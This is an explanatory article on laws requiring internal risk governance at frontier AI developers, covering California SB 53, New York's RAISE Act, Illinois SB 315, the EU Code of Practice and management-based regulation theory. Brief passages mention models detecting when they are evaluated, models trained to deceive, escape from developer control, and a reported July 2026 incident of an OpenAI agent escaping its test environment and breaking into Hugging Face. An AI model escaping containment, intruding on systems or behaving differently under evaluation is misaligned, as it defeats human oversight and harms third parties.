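# Legal requirements for internal risk governance at AI developers

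## What does it mean for the law to require an internal governance structure?

A governance mandate is a legal duty to have certain roles, bodies, procedures or reporting lines inside a company. It concerns how the company organises itself rather than the product it sells. Listed companies must have audit committees, for example, and large banks must have risk committees. In the 2020s legislators began to write such duties for AI developers. The European Union, China and the US states of California, New York and Illinois have all adopted rules that affect how AI developers are managed, some of them only slightly.

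Many of these rules concern the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The AI Act, the EU's general statute on AI, addresses systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm specific to those models. The American laws use the term catastrophic risk and define it with numerical thresholds. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), as copied in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. New York and Illinois later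 adopted this definition.

### Governance mandates and other kinds of rule

A legislature worried about dangerous models can regulate them directly through technical rules, which prescribe a feature or a method. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, a provision known as a kill switch. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparison of nine approaches to frontier AI by the Washington think tank CSIS, found no such provision in the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York.

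A performance standard sets a required result and lets the company choose how to achieve it. The safety chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025 to help developers comply with the AI Act, contains something close to one (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu). Under the chapter, developers should protect their models against a team of roughly ten experienced cybersecurity professionals with several months, up to €1 million and their own attack infrastructure, but no existing access to the company. Developers can largely choose how to keep such a team out.

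A disclosure duty requires a company to tell the public or an official something. CalMatters summarises a California law, separate from SB 53, that requires developers of generative AI to post documentation about their training data. A developer can comply without changing how it trains its models. Liability applies after harm occurs. If a model helped an intruder disable a hospital's computers, the hospital might sue the developer, and a court would decide who pays. The New York State Senate's text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* creates no new right to sue but preserves remedies under existing law.

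A governance mandate regulates the organisation that makes the decisions. Under the EU Code, at least one top executive has the job of supporting and monitoring risk management and may not also run research or product development. This rule does not determine what any model may do. An official can check compliance from organisation charts, minutes and job descriptions, before any harm occurs and without testing a model. However, a company could comply perfectly and still release something dangerous. Scholars call this broader type of rule management-based regulation, because it requires a company to plan and manage its own risks instead of using a prescribed technology or achieving a prescribed outcome.

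Statutes mix these instruments. SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is mostly a disclosure law. It requires a developer to publish a report with each new frontier model and to notify the state of critical safety incidents within 15 days. Its governance provision is one item in a list of ten.

### The parts of a governance structure

European texts call a company's top decision-makers its management body. According to the Code's glossary, this body has an executive function, which is to set strategy and run the business day to day, and a supervisory function, which is to oversee and monitor executive decisions. German companies typically split these functions between two boards. In an American company, a single board of directors supervises, while the chief executive, who often sits on that board, leads the officers who run the business. The glossary's definition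 covers both arrangements.

The three lines model divides risk work among people with different incentives. Those who take a risk must also manage it. At an AI developer, these are the head of research and the teams that train and release models. A separate group, often under a chief risk officer, supports and monitors them and challenges their assessments. Internal auditors, who are independent of both groups, advise the board on whether the arrangement works. The roles are separated because a head of product with a launch date to meet should not be the only judge of whether the launch is safe. The three lines model comes from corporate auditing and finance, and AIUC, an AI underwriting company, has recommended a similar division for financial institutions that use AI. In its proposal, the team deploying a system documents the controls and the remaining risk, and an independent group then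 validates the team's case.

Auditors provide assurance, an independent judgement on whether controls are adequate and actually operate. Internal assurance comes from employees, who know the company well and can examine it all year round but are paid by it. External assurance comes from an outside firm. The Code's glossary treats an outsider as independent only if it has no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and reaches its conclusions free of the developer's control. An auditor examines whether the company did what its rules required, which may include commissioning a model evaluation, such as a test of whether a model can help someone build a weapon, and acting on the result.

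Most of the new law concerns a document that the developer writes. In SB 53 this is the frontier AI framework, defined as the developer's written technical and organisational protocols for assessing, managing and reducing catastrophic risks. In practice the developer states which capabilities would make a model dangerous, how it will test for them, what safeguards it will apply if it finds them, and who decides. The EU version is the Safety and Security Framework. METR (2025), a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, published a template for it that includes a clear allocation of risk responsibilities across the organisation and a reassessment at least once a year. Developers also write a Model Report for each model, which records how they applied the framework to it, as AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* explains. The California legislature noted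 in SB 53 that the major developers already published such frameworks voluntarily, and gave the uneven quality of their reporting as a reason for making it compulsory.

### A scale of mandates

The weakest governance mandate requires a company only to describe how it governs itself, and almost any arrangement will satisfy it. A somewhat stronger law requires the company to name a responsible person, though its effect depends largely on what that person is responsible for. Under the RAISE Act, for example, a large frontier developer must give the state a first, second and third contact, but their duty is to receive officials' inquiries, and they don't need any authority over risk.

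The next kind of duty is to create an independent function, such as the EU Code's risk executive or a compliance department separate from operations. This duty limits who may do what, and it requires the company to pay for people whose job includes disagreeing with its other managers.

Certification requires a named executive to sign a statement that a report is true or that the controls work, and the executive may be held personally responsible if the statement is false. According to LegiPlex's summary, an early draft of SB 1047 would have had a new state division review developers' annual certification reports. SB 53 contains a general ban on materially false or misleading statements, with an exception for statements made reasonably and in good faith.

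An outside audit takes the judgement out of the company's hands, and requiring one by law has proved hard. CSIS reports that the first version of the RAISE Act required the use of outside evaluators, but that this was dropped after fierce opposition, and that California's legislators added a similar requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before final passage. Illinois kept its version. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) point out in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that the state went significantly further than the other two by requiring a yearly independent audit of compliance. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the change as a move from transparency to verification.

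Continuing supervision is at the far end of the range. Under it, as in banking, officials examine a firm year after year and can order it to change. New York has built a small part of this. The RAISE Act places a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator, and charges developers for its running costs. The office can also make rules (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Its first full-time hire was reported in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). By mid-November the office had opened registration and the state's attorney general had announced a separate enforcement unit (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*). Receiving filings and writing rules still falls short of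 sending examiners into a company.

In the table, "large frontier developer" means a company that trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and whose group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

| Regime | Who is covered | Legal force | Date of application | Place on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | Signatories whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk | Voluntary means of showing compliance with binding duties | Underlying duties from 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026; models released before August 2025 by 2 August 2027 | Independent function; outside assurance as appropriate |
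| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Providers of AI for listed sensitive uses, such as hiring, or for safety roles in regulated products | Binding | 2 December 2027 for listed uses; 2 August 2028 for regulated products | Assigned responsibilities within a quality management system |
| EU Digital Services Act | Designated platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | Binding | Four months after designation; late August 2023 for the first group | Independent compliance function; outside audit; supervision by the European Commission |
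| California SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Binding; civil penalties | 1 January 2026 | Description |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Binding; up to $1 million, then $3 million per violation | 1 January 2027 | Description; named contacts; some elements of supervision |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Binding; up to $1 million, then $3 million per violation | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | Description; outside audit |
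| China's algorithm and generative AI rules | Providers of these services to the public in China | Binding | 1 March 2022 (algorithms); 15 August 2023 (generative AI) | Internal management systems with assigned responsibilities |

A stronger requirement can mean that the law specifies more of the governance structure or that someone more independent of the developer inspects it, and a regime may do one without much of the other. Illinois requires developers to describe their structure and undergo an audit, but not to create an independent function, so the auditor will examine whatever structure the developer chose. The EU Code specifies in detail who should be independent of whom but is flexible about outside checking.

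The Code creates no legally binding obligations, as the law firm Paul, Weiss (2025) stresses. The obligations come from Article 55 of the AI Act, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, summarises as four duties: to evaluate models, to assess and mitigate systemic risks, to track and report serious incidents, and to keep models secure. None of the four mentions a risk committee. A developer may prove compliance in some other way, but signing the Code has advantages. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), signatories will have a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty, and the Commission has added that it will focus enforcement for them on whether they adhere to the Code. However, adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance, according to the Code's own list of objectives in the unofficial copy by Zacherl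 (2025), *Code of Practice*. The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began to apply in August 2026. They include requests for information, access to models and recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

California's SB 53 has applied since the start of 2026 (National Law Review, *California Enacts SB 53*, 2025). In Illinois, the disclosure statement and whistleblower duties begin in January 2027, and the framework and audit requirements begin a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The Illinois attorney general can seek penalties up to the same ceilings as in New York (Latham & Watkins, 2026).

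### Having a structure and following a description

A duty to have a governance structure binds a company quite differently from a duty to describe one, though the two can look similar on a list of requirements.

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to write, implement, comply with and publish a framework that describes how it approaches "instituting internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes". The clause does not mention a committee or a risk officer. It arguably still requires some governance, since a developer with none could not truthfully describe any, but the developer chooses what form that governance takes.

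Suppose one developer writes in its framework that its chief executive decides on every release after hearing from the safety team. A competitor writes that it will release no model without the consent of a board committee. Both frameworks would probably satisfy the governance clause. If both chief executives then release a model over everyone else's objections, only the company with the committee has broken the law. New York's text explicitly makes a developer's failure to comply with its own framework a ground for a civil penalty.

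A developer's lawyers thus have a reason to promise little, but some provisions counteract this. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, which makes it difficult to weaken commitments unnoticed. New York's wording is also slightly stricter than California's, since the framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject. How much detail is enough remains unclear, and the new office may have to decide. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) scored the text of SB 53 against one set of ten governance principles and found only partial or vague alignment. It did not assess how developers behave.

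When the duty is to have a structure, an official can check at every company whether a risk executive exists, whom that person reports to and whether the same person also runs a product team. The Code lets a signatory allocate responsibilities differently if its governance structure calls for it, but it still provides a common model for comparison. The familiar danger is symbolic compliance, where a company appoints the executive but makes decisions as before. The Code's drafters evidently had this in mind, since signatories also commit to giving the people with risk duties appropriate staff, money, information and computing power, and to promoting a healthy risk culture. One suggested indicator of such a culture is an anonymous survey showing that staff feel able to raise concerns. Adequate resources and a healthy culture are harder to verify than an organisation chart.

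The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* makes the two duties harder to separate. Its governance clause is identical to California's, but from 2028 the outside auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls, including its "designation and empowerment" of the senior staff responsible for implementation. The audit clause does not itself require a developer to appoint such staff, but a developer that has not appointed them, or has given them no power, should expect the auditor to report it. The developer must then publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

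## Why regulate a company's management instead of its models?

The main argument for regulating management is that a government sometimes can neither write a good technical rule nor measure the outcome it cares about. In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) drew on American rules about food safety, chemical accidents and the use of toxic chemicals to work out when this is likely. Coglianese, a law professor, has since extended the argument to AI.

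### Planning, acting and output

A firm plans, acts and produces outputs, which include harm to other people as well as goods for sale. Regulators can intervene at any of these stages. Technical rules apply to the firm's actions, performance standards to its outputs, and management-based rules to its planning. Under a management-based rule, the firm must look for hazards, choose its own controls, check that they work and correct them when they don't.

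Meat inspection shows why a government might prefer to regulate planning. American inspectors traditionally examined carcasses by sight and smell, which does not reveal microbes. Laboratory tests do, but perishable meat sometimes has to leave the plant before the results arrive. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture therefore required meat and poultry companies to adopt a system called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP). Each company maps its production process, finds the points at which it can control a hazard, sets a limit for each point and records what it does when the process exceeds that limit. The regulation gives examples of hazards but lets the company set the limits, as frontier AI frameworks let the developer do.

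### Does frontier AI meet the two conditions?

Under Coglianese and Lazer's test, the choice of regulation depends on what officials can find out at reasonable cost. If they can measure the harm, or something closely correlated with it, a performance standard will usually work. If firms operate in similar ways and their technology is stable, officials can write a good technical rule for all of them. The case for management-based regulation is strongest when harm is hard to measure and firms differ widely or change quickly, because the firms then know much more than the government about their own hazards.

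Frontier AI clearly meets the condition about measurement. The new laws mainly target catastrophes, which are rare, so a regulator cannot count them as it would tonnes of emissions. Chemical safety regulators have the same problem, because no laboratory test shows that a plant handles its chemicals safely and serious accidents are already unlikely. Officials could instead measure a proxy, such as a model's score on a test of dangerous capabilities. However, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) described current evaluation methods as ad hoc and not yet scientifically rigorous. It also cited evidence that models can often detect when they are being evaluated, in which case a good score may be weak evidence of how a model behaves in use.

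The condition about variety is harder to assess. The federal rule on chemical process safety covered more than 25,000 facilities, from pharmaceutical plants to wastewater works, but *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan 2025) puts the number of frontier developers in the United States at five to ten. These companies also copy one another. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that performs better when it has more computing power to reason before it answers, and nearly all of OpenAI's competitors soon adopted the approach. A regulator could plausibly get to know each developer well.

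But Coglianese and Lazer count an industry as uniform only if its technology is also stable over time, and the o1 episode shows that AI technology is not. A technical rule written in early 2024 would probably have been based on the size of the training run and missed the change. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, emphasise that AI systems also vary in their design, their training data and above all their uses, which range from cancer screening to film recommendations. Much of that variety has little to do with the few frontier developers, although a single general-purpose model can have a similar range of uses.

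Frontier AI therefore passes the test mainly because the technology changes fast and the harm is hard to measure. Close oversight is more affordable because there are few developers. Coglianese and Lazer observe that having officials approve every plan in advance becomes prohibitively expensive when there are many sites. This is barely a problem with ten companies. They also note that the test can have different results for different parts of a problem. For example, a performance standard may suit protecting a model from theft, and the EU Code takes roughly that approach.

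### Getting a company to plan honestly

A duty to plan does little good unless the company plans seriously and then carries out the plan. Coglianese and Lazer model these as two decisions. Planning costs the company C. Carrying out the plan brings a payoff M, which may be negative. The company learns M only after planning, so it decides whether to plan based on the expected value, E(M). The expected penalty is P₁ for not planning and P₂ for planning without following through. The company will plan if E(M) − C is greater than −P₁, and will then carry out the plan if M is greater than −P₂.

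Without any penalties, there are four possibilities.

| Does the firm expect planning to pay? | Does carrying out the plan pay? | What the law must require | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Nothing | Voluntary environmental management schemes in Europe |
| No | Yes | Planning | A Massachusetts law under which users of toxic chemicals must write a reduction plan but need not follow it |
| Yes | No | Carrying out the plan | A firm studies its waste to save money and finds that the best improvement would cost more than it saves |
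| No | No | Both | Food safety, because contamination is hard to trace to one plant |

Catastrophic risk from AI probably belongs in the bottom row. A developer has commercial reasons to find and fix ordinary faults in its models, because they annoy customers. But if it prevents a cyberattack on a hospital that has never bought its products, most of the benefit goes to the hospital and its patients.

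The model also shows how a well-meant law could discourage planning. Suppose a firm sees a 10% chance that planning will reveal a way to save $1 million, and otherwise expects nothing. E(M) is then $100,000, and the firm will plan if planning costs less than that. Now suppose the government requires firms to act on whatever they discover, and there is also a 10% chance of discovering a hazard that costs $2 million to fix. E(M) falls to minus $100,000, and the firm is better off not planning. For this reason, a law that only held AI developers to their voluntary safety plans could lead them to write weaker plans or none. California's SB 53 avoids part of the problem by making such plans compulsory, but developers still largely decide how hard to look for dangers.

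### Enforced self-regulation and meta-regulation

Other scholars reached similar ideas by asking how far the state can rely on companies to police themselves. The Australian criminologist John Braithwaite proposed enforced self-regulation in 1982 and developed it with Ian Ayres in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). Under this scheme, each company writes its own rules and submits them to an agency, which approves them or sends them back. The company's compliance staff enforce the rules day to day, and the state can punish violations as it would violations of its own regulations. New York's RAISE Act resembles this scheme in that a developer that breaks its own framework risks a civil penalty, but the developer does not need official approval before adopting the framework.

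Meta-regulation is a broader term for state regulation of how companies regulate themselves. In *The Open Corporation* (2002), one of the main texts on the subject, Christine Parker argued that the law should hold companies responsible for the quality of their self-regulation, and that companies should open their internal decisions to employees, outsiders and public values. Neil Gunningham studied Australian workplace safety law, which required employers to manage risks systematically instead of only following detailed rules. Julia Black gave a more general reason for such methods. In her account of "decentred" regulation, knowledge and power are spread among many organisations, so no government has enough of either to control an industry by command. She later examined how such methods failed in the financial crisis, when regulators relied too heavily on banks' own risk controls.

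All of these differ from leaving firms alone because the state sets the goal and can step in when a company's efforts are inadequate. Coglianese and Nash, in *Using Public Law to Shape Private Organizations*, describe the government as a "meta-regulator" that directs organisations to regulate themselves but keeps the power to oversee how well they do it. The government also has to use that power. Fiona Simon criticised meta-regulation in a book that studied the regulation of electricity companies in Australia. Coglianese (2020), in *Regulatory Abdication in Practice*, replied that the regulators in her study were passive, defensive and weak, so the case showed abdication rather than meta-regulation. The distinction is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to disprove, since a defender could reclassify almost any failure as abdication. In practice, a legislature has to consider whether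 its own regulator will have the staff and the will to intervene.

According to Lawfare, officials in the US executive branch have been considering a self-regulatory organisation for AI, to which all frontier developers would belong. Its rules would be legally binding, and a developer could appeal against its decisions to a supervising agency and then to a federal court. This is close to enforced self-regulation, except that the industry would write one set of rules together.

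### Leashes for AI

Coglianese and Crum prefer to think of AI regulation as a leash, which allows movement but only works while somebody is holding it, rather than as the popular "guardrails." A guardrail keeps vehicles on a known road and needs nobody to operate it, but AI has too many uses, and they change too quickly, for a regulator to map the roads in advance.

Under this approach, a company would document what its AI system is meant to do and how it might fail. It would then repeatedly plan, act, check the results and make corrections. The law could also require specific practices, such as adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make the system misbehave. The requirements would be stricter for systems that could do more damage or had a bad record. For example, if a training method had already led to leaks of sensitive information, the regulator might require more frequent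 monitoring or insist on approving the company's plan.

Coglianese and Crum's best example is a 2018 accident in Arizona, in which a self-driving test car killed a woman crossing a road at night. The car's software detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but did not identify her as a pedestrian. They suggest that an outside reviewer of the company's safety plan might have asked for more testing at night. Nobody can know whether that would have saved her, but a reviewer does not need to know how to build a product to ask under what conditions the company has tested it.

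### Regulating the entity

Every law also needs a trigger, the fact that determines who must obey it. Earlier AI proposals mostly used a property of the model, especially the number of computing operations used to train it. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that this trigger was useful because large training runs need scarce chips and energy that officials can track, and because the size of a run once roughly indicated what the model could do.

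Ball and Ramakrishnan, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, argue that the amount of computation used to train a model is no longer a good proxy for its capabilities. OpenAI's o1-mini was much smaller than o1 and almost certainly below the threshold of 10^26 operations in California's vetoed SB 1047, yet it beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. It is also increasingly unclear which computation to count, because a developer may use one model to generate training data for another, restart a failed training run, or let a model continue learning after release. Each of these ambiguities gives companies a way to stay just below the threshold.

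If a law instead applied to models with dangerous capabilities, developers would have a reason not to look for those capabilities. Regulating particular uses of models has different problems. Under HB 1709, a Texas bill that Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss, an employer might have needed a written impact assessment just to advertise a job on social media. Users also can't do much about a tendency to deceive that a model acquired in training.

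They therefore propose that the law should cover companies, for instance any that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year or plan to do so in the current one. They compare AI developers to banks rather than drug makers. A drug rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory, but a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe financial product risky overnight. Similarly, a widely used AI model needs continuous protection against new attacks. Rules about the properties of models would also not cover risks that come from elsewhere in the company, such as a spy stealing a valuable training method, an employee sabotaging safety systems, or the company quietly abolishing an internal committee meant to prevent such things.

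The case for regulating companies leaves open what the law should require of them. Ball and Ramakrishnan list possible duties without endorsing them, ranging from public disclosure to constant inspection, as at nuclear power plants. Intermediate options include a chief risk officer who reports directly to the board and independent auditors for especially risky decisions. Regulating the company also makes some duties easier to write. For example, a law could require a developer to report every few months on any dangerous capabilities it had found, so nobody would have to decide whether an updated model counts as a new one.

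The three state laws combine the two approaches by defining a large frontier developer by both the size of a training run and the group's revenue. Ball and Ramakrishnan regard such combinations as a sensible intermediate step. One objection they consider is that a company could escape regulation by splitting itself up, which is harder when the whole group's revenue counts. But a well-funded laboratory with little revenue could spend billions on research and stay below the revenue threshold, whereas a test based on spending would cover it.

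Some proponents of regulating companies instead of models admit that their approach may also cover too little. If dangerous capabilities spread to many smaller developers, rules for the largest companies will not be enough, and these proponents have no very good answer to that problem.

### Trust but verify

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, requested the California Report in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047. The report's principle of "trust but verify" starts from the same observation as Coglianese and Lazer's theory, that companies know the most about their own products. In the report, Bommasani and colleagues want policymakers to draw on this expertise but also want independent people to check what companies say.

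The report defends the second part with historical examples. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful, while their public campaigns cast doubt on the evidence. The first warning the United States required on cigarette packets, in 1966, was a single line. ExxonMobil's researchers projected global warming with an accuracy of 63% to 83%, while the company publicly called such projections speculative. The report explicitly does not attribute the same motives to AI companies. Even so, the examples weaken the case for relying on internal risk assessment alone. These companies had assessed the risks competently, but the knowledge did the public little good because outsiders could not see or test it.

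The report does not endorse any particular law. Most of its recommendations concern disclosure, outside evaluation and whistleblower protection, and none of these requires a risk committee or an independent risk officer. Its section on whistleblowers is still relevant to governance, because many existing protections cover only reports of illegal conduct, and a company that releases a model in violation of its own safety policy may not have broken any law. Making the policy legally binding narrows this gap, because an employee who reports such a release is then reporting illegal conduct.

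### Objections and replies

A regulator who knows too little to write technical rules may also know too little to judge a company's plan, a difficulty that Coglianese and Lazer take seriously. American meat inspectors were present in every plant, but they could check only whether a company followed its food safety plan, not whether the plan was good. Companies may also leave out hazards that inspectors are unlikely to find on their own, especially those that are expensive to control. These may be the hazards for which the government most needs the company's knowledge.

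Possible remedies for superficial compliance include access to internal records, whistleblower protection, advance approval of plans, and outside audits. But an auditor that the company chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient, so the regulator has to supervise the auditor too. These remedies should work better for a few AI developers than for thousands of food plants, provided the government can hire people who understand the technology. A later section examines how often companies comply only on paper and whether such rules have reduced harm in other industries.

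Another objection is that an AI developer's private interest may be a poor guide to the public's. A food company that poisons its customers loses their business, so it has some reason to plan well even without inspectors. The victims of an AI-assisted attack may have no connection to the developer. Management-based regulation leaves many decisions to the company, so it seems least suitable where it is most needed. In Coglianese and Lazer's model, the solution is to raise the penalties or the chance of detection until planning and following through become worthwhile for the company. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million. A company with annual revenue of $500 million, the minimum for coverage, takes in about $1.4 million a day. If it had an even chance of escaping detection, the expected fine would equal about nine hours of revenue. Bad publicity and lawsuits would add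 to the cost, but the tobacco industry's largest legal settlement came more than 40 years after the evidence of harm.

Vague duties can also favour large incumbents, which can afford lawyers to interpret words such as "appropriate" and may have enough influence to get lenient interpretations. Coglianese and Lazer warn that imprecise rules make it easier for companies to win over inspectors and exploit ambiguities, while very precise rules remove the flexibility that justified the approach. Some agencies keep the binding rule general and publish detailed non-binding guidance, although companies may come to treat it as law. High thresholds are simpler and protect small companies well. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's example, start-ups that spend far less than $1 billion on research would have no duties. Thresholds do less for a new competitor that has just crossed the line and faces rivals with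 established compliance departments.

Legislators may adopt management rules and believe they have dealt with the problem without deciding how much risk is acceptable. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that no law or current proposal requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate. It adds that each of the three leading developers has weakened or worked around its own commitments in the past two years. This criticism applies more to the American state laws than to the EU AI Act, which requires developers to mitigate systemic risks, not only to describe how they would do so. Even Coglianese and Nash, who support management-based methods, concluded in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* that the results were unlikely to be large or reliable enough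 to make these methods the mainstay of environmental protection.

The usual reply is that a government can regulate both. The Department of Agriculture combined its planning requirements for meat companies with limits on salmonella and E. coli. Coglianese and Crum would accept a rule that a chatbot must direct users to a crisis line if they ask how to harm themselves, alongside a general duty to manage risk. For catastrophic risks, it is hard to decide what the limit should be, and governments have mostly avoided writing one down so far. ARI (2026) reported in August that the Trump administration was regularly preventing the release of frontier models based on unspecified criteria. Developers therefore face a substantive limit, but they cannot plan to meet it because the criteria have not been published.

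## How does the EU Code of Practice divide responsibility for systemic risk?

The AI Act gives frontier developers a general duty to deal with systemic risk, but no EU statute requires them to appoint a risk officer. Commitment 8 in the safety chapter of the voluntary Code of Practice turns that duty into responsibilities for particular parts of the company.

### From the AI Act to an organisation chart

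Article 55 places the general duty on providers of the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. Article 56 provides for codes of practice, which should cover how providers assess and manage systemic risk, in proportion to that risk.

Commitment 8 fits under these articles because its drafters treated good organisation as a way of reducing risk. The glossary in *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's copy of the official text, lists governance mitigations alongside technical safeguards and protection against theft. On this reading, a company with nobody independent to check its risk assessments has neglected one way of reducing risk.

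Until a harmonised European standard (a formal technical standard) exists, a provider may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance with the Act. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, may still disagree that the provider complies. CSET slightly overstates the main benefit of signing when it describes it as a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will assume a signatory that follows the Code also complies with the Act. Article 55 reserves that presumption for companies that follow harmonised standards. A provider could be fined only for breaking the Act, not the Code.

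### Four responsibilities

Measure 8.1 requires signatories to define who is responsible for systemic risk at every level of the organisation. These levels are the board in its supervisory role (or another suitable independent body), the top executives, the operational teams and, "if available", the internal and external assurance providers.

This general duty lets a company divide the work to suit its structure. Under the measure, a signatory is presumed to have fulfilled the duty if it meets four more detailed conditions, one for each responsibility.

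| Responsibility | Who must hold it for the presumption to apply | Rule for smaller firms |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight of how the company assesses and mitigates risk | A specific board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, or one or more suitable independent bodies | One board member may have the main responsibility |
| Ownership, meaning management of the risks and of the response to serious incidents | Top executives who also run the activities that create the risk, such as the head of research, with managers below them responsible for parts of it | No special rule |
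| Support and monitoring, including risk assessments | At least one top executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not also run research, product development or similar core business | At least one top executive |
| Assurance to the board that the processes are adequate | A head of internal audit or similar, with an internal audit function or equivalent, and external assurance as appropriate | The board periodically assesses the processes itself |

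The arrangement is essentially the three lines model with a board committee above it. It makes sense for the executives who control the work that creates a risk to own that risk, even though they also have the strongest reason to release the model. If somebody else owned it, the executives could treat safety as that person's problem.

In July 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. At a company that followed the Code's division of responsibility, the head of research would manage the response to such an incident. The risk executive would assess whether the test procedures had been adequate and reassess the risk. The head of internal audit would tell the board whether both had followed the company's rules.

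The strictest part of Measure 8.1 is the separation between owning a risk and monitoring it. Monitoring includes the risk assessments, so the head of research owns the risk but someone else estimates how large it is. However, the measure does not give the risk executive a veto over releases, a right to address the board or protection against dismissal, and both executives will usually report to the same chief executive.

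### Resources and risk culture

Measure 8.2 requires the management body to oversee whether everyone responsible for managing systemic risk has appropriate staff, money, information and computing power. Without this requirement, a developer could formally satisfy the monitoring condition by appointing a risk executive with two assistants and no access to the models.

Computing power is an unusual item in a governance rule, but a safety team can't test a large model properly without running it many times. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* suggested that evaluation teams would need enough computing power to run long tests, repeat them and run several in parallel, and that at least 20 business days would usually be long enough for an assessment. Measure 8.2 itself sets no minimum budget or headcount, so the AI Office would have to argue from the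 risks of a particular model that a team was too small.

Under Measure 8.3, signatories promote a healthy risk culture, so that people with risk jobs take a "reasoned and balanced approach". The measure lists seven examples of indicators:

- leaders set the tone, for instance by explaining the company's Framework to staff;
- staff can challenge decisions about systemic risk;
- incentives and independence discourage excessive risk-taking and biased assessments;
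- anonymous surveys find that staff understand the Framework and feel able to raise concerns;
- staff use internal reporting channels, and the company acts on the reports;
- the company tells workers about its whistleblower policy every year;
- the company does not retaliate against people who give the authorities information about systemic risks.

A company can document that it emails staff about its whistleblower policy every year, but a survey it designed itself is weak evidence that a researcher could safely object to a launch. The Code joins its seven examples with "and/or", so a signatory does not have to show all of them.

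### Smaller firms and the written description

The Code simplifies Measure 8.1 for small and medium enterprises, which in EU law have fewer than 250 employees, and for small mid-caps, which have fewer than 750. Both categories also have financial limits. A company of 80 people has little need for an internal audit department, and its board can do a simpler version of the work, for example by reviewing and approving the company's periodic assessment of its Framework.

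Few firms can use this relief now, because training a model above the threshold is expensive. The chairs of the drafting groups assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties. But they warned that hundreds of models might exceed 10^25 operations within a few years, and urged the Commission to update the threshold. If it does not, the simplified rules could become much more important.

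Under Measure 1.1, signatories of any size must describe in their Safety and Security Framework how they allocate responsibility for systemic risk. A company must confirm the Framework, meaning that it has completed the required internal approvals, within four weeks of notifying the Commission that the model meets the systemic-risk criteria and at least two weeks before placing the model on the market. It must then give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming it, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

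Signatories publish only a summary of the Framework, and only where publication is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk. The public therefore may not learn who monitors risk at a given company.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer with 900 employees has trained a model above the threshold. Its board has an audit committee that already oversees systemic risk. The head of research, one of the top executives, runs model training and leads the whole safety team. The company has no internal audit.

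It meets the oversight condition, and it meets the ownership condition because a head of research is one of the Code's examples of a suitable risk owner. It does not meet the monitoring condition, because the only executive who checks the risk processes also runs the research that creates the risk. It also does not meet the assurance condition, because nobody has the job of telling the audit committee whether those processes work.

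The simplest way for a company to fix its monitoring is to assign the job to an existing top executive, such as its general counsel. The safety staff who test models for dangerous capabilities and write the risk assessments would then need to report to the general counsel. Those who build safeguards can stay with the head of research, who owns the risk and is therefore responsible for mitigating it.

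Assurance probably requires one new employee, a head of internal audit who reports to the audit committee and buys most of the audit work from an outside firm. The Code accepts an internal audit function "or equivalent", which arguably covers this arrangement. The AI Office might still want more in-house staff at a company training very dangerous models.

| Part of the company | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
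| Audit committee of the board | Oversees systemic risk | Oversees systemic risk and receives audit reports |
| Head of research | Trains models and leads all safety work | Trains models, owns the risk and leads the staff who build safeguards |
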